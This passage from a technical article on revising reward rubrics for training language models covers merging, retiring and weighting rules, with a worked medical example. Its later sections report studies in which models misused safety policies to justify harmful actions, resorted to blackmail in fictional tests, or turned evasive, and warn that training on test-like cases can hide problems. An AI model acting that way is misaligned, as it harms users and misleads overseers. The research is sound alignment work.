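Dropout needs no extra grader calls, but it does not correct an unbalanced rubric. If patches make up a third of the full rubric, they also make up about a third of the average subset. Dropout also removes safety rules as often as any others. The researchers suggest exempting rules that must always apply, but they have not tested this.

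A gate on essential criteria addresses the balance more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model on questions about images and label each criterion essential or additional. An answer that fails any essential criterion scores zero, however many additional ones it meets. The full method, which also changes how criteria are graded, beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. On hard prompts, every answer in a group may fail an essential criterion. They then all score zero, which gives GRPO no training signal.

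### Merging and retiring rules

Between rounds, developers can remove overlap between criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives an example in which one answer explains both the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours. It loses to a less informative answer whose single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. If one criterion replaced the three, the recommendation would earn credit only once.

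Shortening a rubric can remove useful rules. *Rubricon* (2026) measured how well model-written rubrics agreed with human ones. A single selected draft, with 20.6 criteria per task, had a correlation of 0.364. Pooling all five drafts raised the correlation to 0.402 but gave 103.2 criteria per task. Adding and removing criteria selectively did best, with a correlation of 0.428 and 32.3 criteria. The pooled rubric contained useful rules that the single draft lacked, but most of its criteria were unnecessary.

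To merge rules consistently, developers need a definition of overlap. *CriterAlign* (2026) treats a new rule as redundant if an existing one has the same intent, is broader or narrower, or covers at least 70% of its meaning. "Be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" therefore count as one rule. This definition misses overlap between rules on different subjects, which developers can detect only by comparing the rules' verdicts.

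A language model can do the initial sorting of criteria. *APTER* (2026) uses one to look for overlap and mark each criterion to keep, modify or delete. But the model needs to be reasonably capable. In *MAC* (2026), which learned lists of rules for a different task, 3-billion-parameter models repeated themselves and tended to add rules instead of editing them.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues against merging similar rules. Its method has a model write criteria from several different roles and removes only exact duplicates. Agreement between roles may show that a point is important, and merging would reduce that point's influence. This argument is weaker for patches, because they may all come from one search for failures. Developers can also give a merged rule more weight if they decide it deserves it.

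Deciding which rules to retire requires knowing where they came from. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) distinguishes rules based on particular test cases from rules based on the subject itself. A limit on contract length belongs in the rubric if a professional standard sets it, but not if someone inferred it from three failing cases that happened to exceed it. The two rules can have identical wording, so nobody can tell them apart without a record of their origins.

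For each rule, that record should include the failure that prompted it, the answers that showed the failure, the round, and what the developers were willing to give up to fix it. The last item also helps an auditor tell drift from an intended change. RubricArmor and AMARIS store past failures and repairs for a similar purpose, but neither records what developers value.

When developers retire a rule, they should keep the prompts on which the original failure occurred as a regression test. After every training round, the grader applies the old rule to new answers to these prompts, but the result does not affect the reward. If the failure has returned in 5% of answers, checking 59 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

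*RARE* includes something close to this test. The researchers followed 940 replacements of criteria, each made when all eight scripts had full marks on the old ones. All eight new scripts still had full marks on the old criteria in 56.0% of cases halfway through training and 66.3% at the end, when the average score on those criteria was 95.7%. Some failures were inevitable because the system replaced criteria when all eight scripts happened to pass. The rise in the second half of training is reassuring, but without a run that kept the old criteria, we can't tell whether removing them did any harm.

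### Specific rules or general principles

Developers could go further and replace most of their rules with a few general principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using models that choose the better of two answers. One set of principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power. The other consisted of nine ways of asking which answer was best for humanity.

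The general principles worked almost as well on most of the targeted traits, and they were better than training on human feedback for recognising ordinary harmful answers. They worked on the traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. When the researchers used them alone as a reward, the trained model became evasive after about 250 steps. Adding human judgements of helpfulness prevented this. The models are now old, and many of the tests measured only a model's stated preferences.

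Kundu and colleagues also worried that a short constitution leaves important value questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on their work to argue that the model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, in ways that are hard to see before release. This gives values another way to drift over repeated rounds, because a new grader may interpret the same principle differently.

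Newer experiments focus more on explanations than on brevity. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of a specification with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one also explained the reasons behind them, and one added many detailed subrules, at about the same length as the explanations. The researchers trained models on documents about each version and then on examples of good behaviour.

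Both subrules and explanations improved behaviour in new situations. With the rules alone, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. The experiment supports giving reasons for specific rules, but it did not test replacing the rules.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to patching. Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions such as blackmail in 22% of fictional tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant avoiding very similar traps lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user asked for advice on an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less data, and the resulting model did better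 on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on test-like cases can hide a problem without solving it. Most of these experiments used supervised examples, not rubrics.

Specific rules are still useful for controlling drift because people can check them. When a criterion names an exact value, Yu and colleagues have a model extract that value from the answer and a program compare it with the correct one. In their audits, they found that this reduced undeserved credit. Specific rules are also easier to contest. A doctor can object to "recommends repeating the test after six weeks" by describing a patient for whom that is wrong, but it is much harder to show that a grader has misapplied "best for the patient".

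A detailed written specification can still be inconsistent. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, wrote more than 300,000 requests that set one principle against another and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in developers' specifications. But developers can fix a contradiction once someone finds it in the text.

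A middle course is to select principles from an existing list. *C3AI* (2025) reduced 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 before training. For a rubric that developers patch repeatedly, the evidence favors a short list of specific rules, each with its reason, over a single broad principle.

### Revising a rubric with fifteen rules

The medical rubric from earlier had ten original rules, including one on conciseness, and five patches that each reward an answer for mentioning a specific item. Suppose the items are side effects, drug interactions, when to see a doctor, emergency warning signs, and a disclaimer that the answer cannot replace a doctor.

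According to the record, the developers added the disclaimer rule after one answer was written as if it came from the user's own doctor. They retire that rule and keep a regression test for it. They merge the rules on seeing a doctor and on warning signs into a single rule, "says which symptoms need medical care, and how soon". The rules on side effects and interactions also overlap, but the developers keep them separate, at half a point each, because graders often pass a criterion when one of its parts is missing. They also raise conciseness to 1.5 points.

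| Rule | Points before | Share before | Points after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine other original rules | 9 | 60% | 9 | 72% |
| Conciseness | 1 | 6.7% | 1.5 | 12% |
| Side effects | 1 | 6.7% | 0.5 | 4% |
| Drug interactions | 1 | 6.7% | 0.5 | 4% |
| When to see a doctor | 1 | 6.7% | merged | – |
| Emergency warning signs | 1 | 6.7% | merged | – |
| Which symptoms need care, and how soon | – | – | 1 | 8% |
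| Disclaimer | 1 | 6.7% | retired | – |
| Total | 15 | 100% | 12.5 | 100% |

Under the old weights, a long answer with all five mentions beat a concise answer with none by 0.27. Under the new weights, it wins by only 0.04, and it loses by 0.04 to a concise answer that says which symptoms need care. The developers have therefore decided that brevity matters more than a complete list of side effects and interactions, but less than all the safety information combined.

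The revision also restores most of conciseness's effect on training. The next table uses the pass rates and overlap assumed earlier for this rubric.

| | Ten original rules | Fifteen rules | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of conciseness | 10% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Influence of the patches | none | 90% | 58% |
| Cost of breaking conciseness (standard deviations) | 1.45 | 0.46 | 1.32 |

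The pass rates will change as a model trains on the revised rubric, so the developers need to repeat the calculation with the next model's answers. If they continue training the current policy, it may also keep adding disclaimers after the rule that rewarded them is gone, because only the conciseness rule now discourages them.
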